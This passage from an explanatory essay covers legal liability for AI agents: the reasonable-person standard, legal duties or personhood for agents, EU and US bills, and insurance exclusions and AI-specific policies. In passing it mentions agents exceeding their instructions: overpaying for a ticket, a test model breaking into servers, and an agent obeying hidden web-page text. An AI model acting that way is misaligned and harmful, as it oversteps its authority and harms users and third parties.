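Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions, so a company could escape these rules by replacing its employees with software. To prevent this, they argue, courts should judge what the program does by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Using an AI agent instead of a human one would then not reduce the care anyone owes.

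This approach spares courts from looking for a state of mind in a language model. A court could instead ask what a reasonable assistant would have done. An assistant told to find a refundable ticket under €300 would plainly not have paid €740 for a non-refundable one.

Comparing an agent to a human assistant is less helpful when the two fail differently. A human would not obey hidden text on a web page, but may forget a task that an agent always completes. LawAI warns that courts may overlook such differences if they treat an AI's conduct like a person's. The reasonable-person standard could then be too strict about some errors and too lenient about others, such as copying a thousand files in a second because each copy looked harmless.

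Even if AI systems had intentions, now or in the future, victims would still need someone with money to compensate them.

### Legal status for agents

LawAI proposes giving AI agents legal duties of their own, so that vicarious liability could apply. A court could then find that an agent had broken a duty and order the company behind it to pay. LawAI also thinks courts would develop better rules if they could discuss AI systems directly, without pretending a human had acted.

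Legal duties for AI agents may be unnecessary where courts can hold the company liable by attributing the agent's act to it, as the court in Kiel did. Such duties would matter most where liability depends on a standard of conduct and no human was careless, though product liability already covers some of those cases.

Full legal personality would go further, because an agent could then own property and owe debts. A company might give its riskiest agents almost no money and leave victims to sue them. Compulsory insurance or minimum capital for agents could reduce this danger, but lawmakers could require the company to carry insurance without making its agents legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but in 2020 it decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws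 against granting it to AI.

### What lawmakers are considering

The 2026 testing incidents revived the debate in Europe. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was sufficient (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the new rules to cover development and testing.

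Van Sparrentak is right that there is a gap here. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service, and only natural persons can claim compensation. A company whose servers a test model breaks into therefore has to rely on national negligence law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute made a similar point about European businesses when interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

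In the United States, the White House favours lawsuits over new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports experts' doubts that existing law covers agents that go beyond what anyone wanted. Several bills would address this:

- The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).
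- A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, explains.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
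- A Senate draft described in Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* would let people sue developers over financial harm as well as injury. Ana's €440 might therefore be recoverable under it, unlike under the EU directive.

Some proposals would reduce liability instead. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits and disclosure. This could encourage companies to be open about failures, but injured people would have to cover their own losses unless a fund or insurer paid.

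### How insurers treat agents

A victim may recover little if the liable company cannot pay, and many agent providers are young companies. Ordinary business insurance was not designed for agents. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, cyber policies often require an attack or a security failure, and professional liability policies cover customers' financial losses from faulty services. If a business's agent orders 10,000 parts instead of 1,000 and nobody attacked it, the business may have no policy that clearly covers its own loss.

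Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability cover. An exclusion for generative AI could remove cover for most agents, because nearly all of them run on language models. Since the exclusions are optional, a business can only tell whether one applies by reading its own policy.

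Insurers worry especially about many losses at once, because a faulty update to a widely used model could make thousands of agents fail on the same day. They also lack the long claims history they usually use to set prices. Jones Day reports that insurers in Europe are already tightening conditions and taking the new Product Liability Directive into account in their premiums.

Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's market in London that can pay for legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate links insurance for agents to its tests.

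Such policies can improve safety if insurers charge more for agents that can make payments or delete data without confirmation. But most protect the business that buys them, up to a limit and subject to conditions. The Product Liability Directive does not require manufacturers to have insurance, although the Commission must report on its availability by December 2030. If an uninsured agent provider goes bankrupt, Ana would have to seek compensation for her photographs from the model provider or another liable company. If no other company is liable, she would depend on a national compensation scheme.
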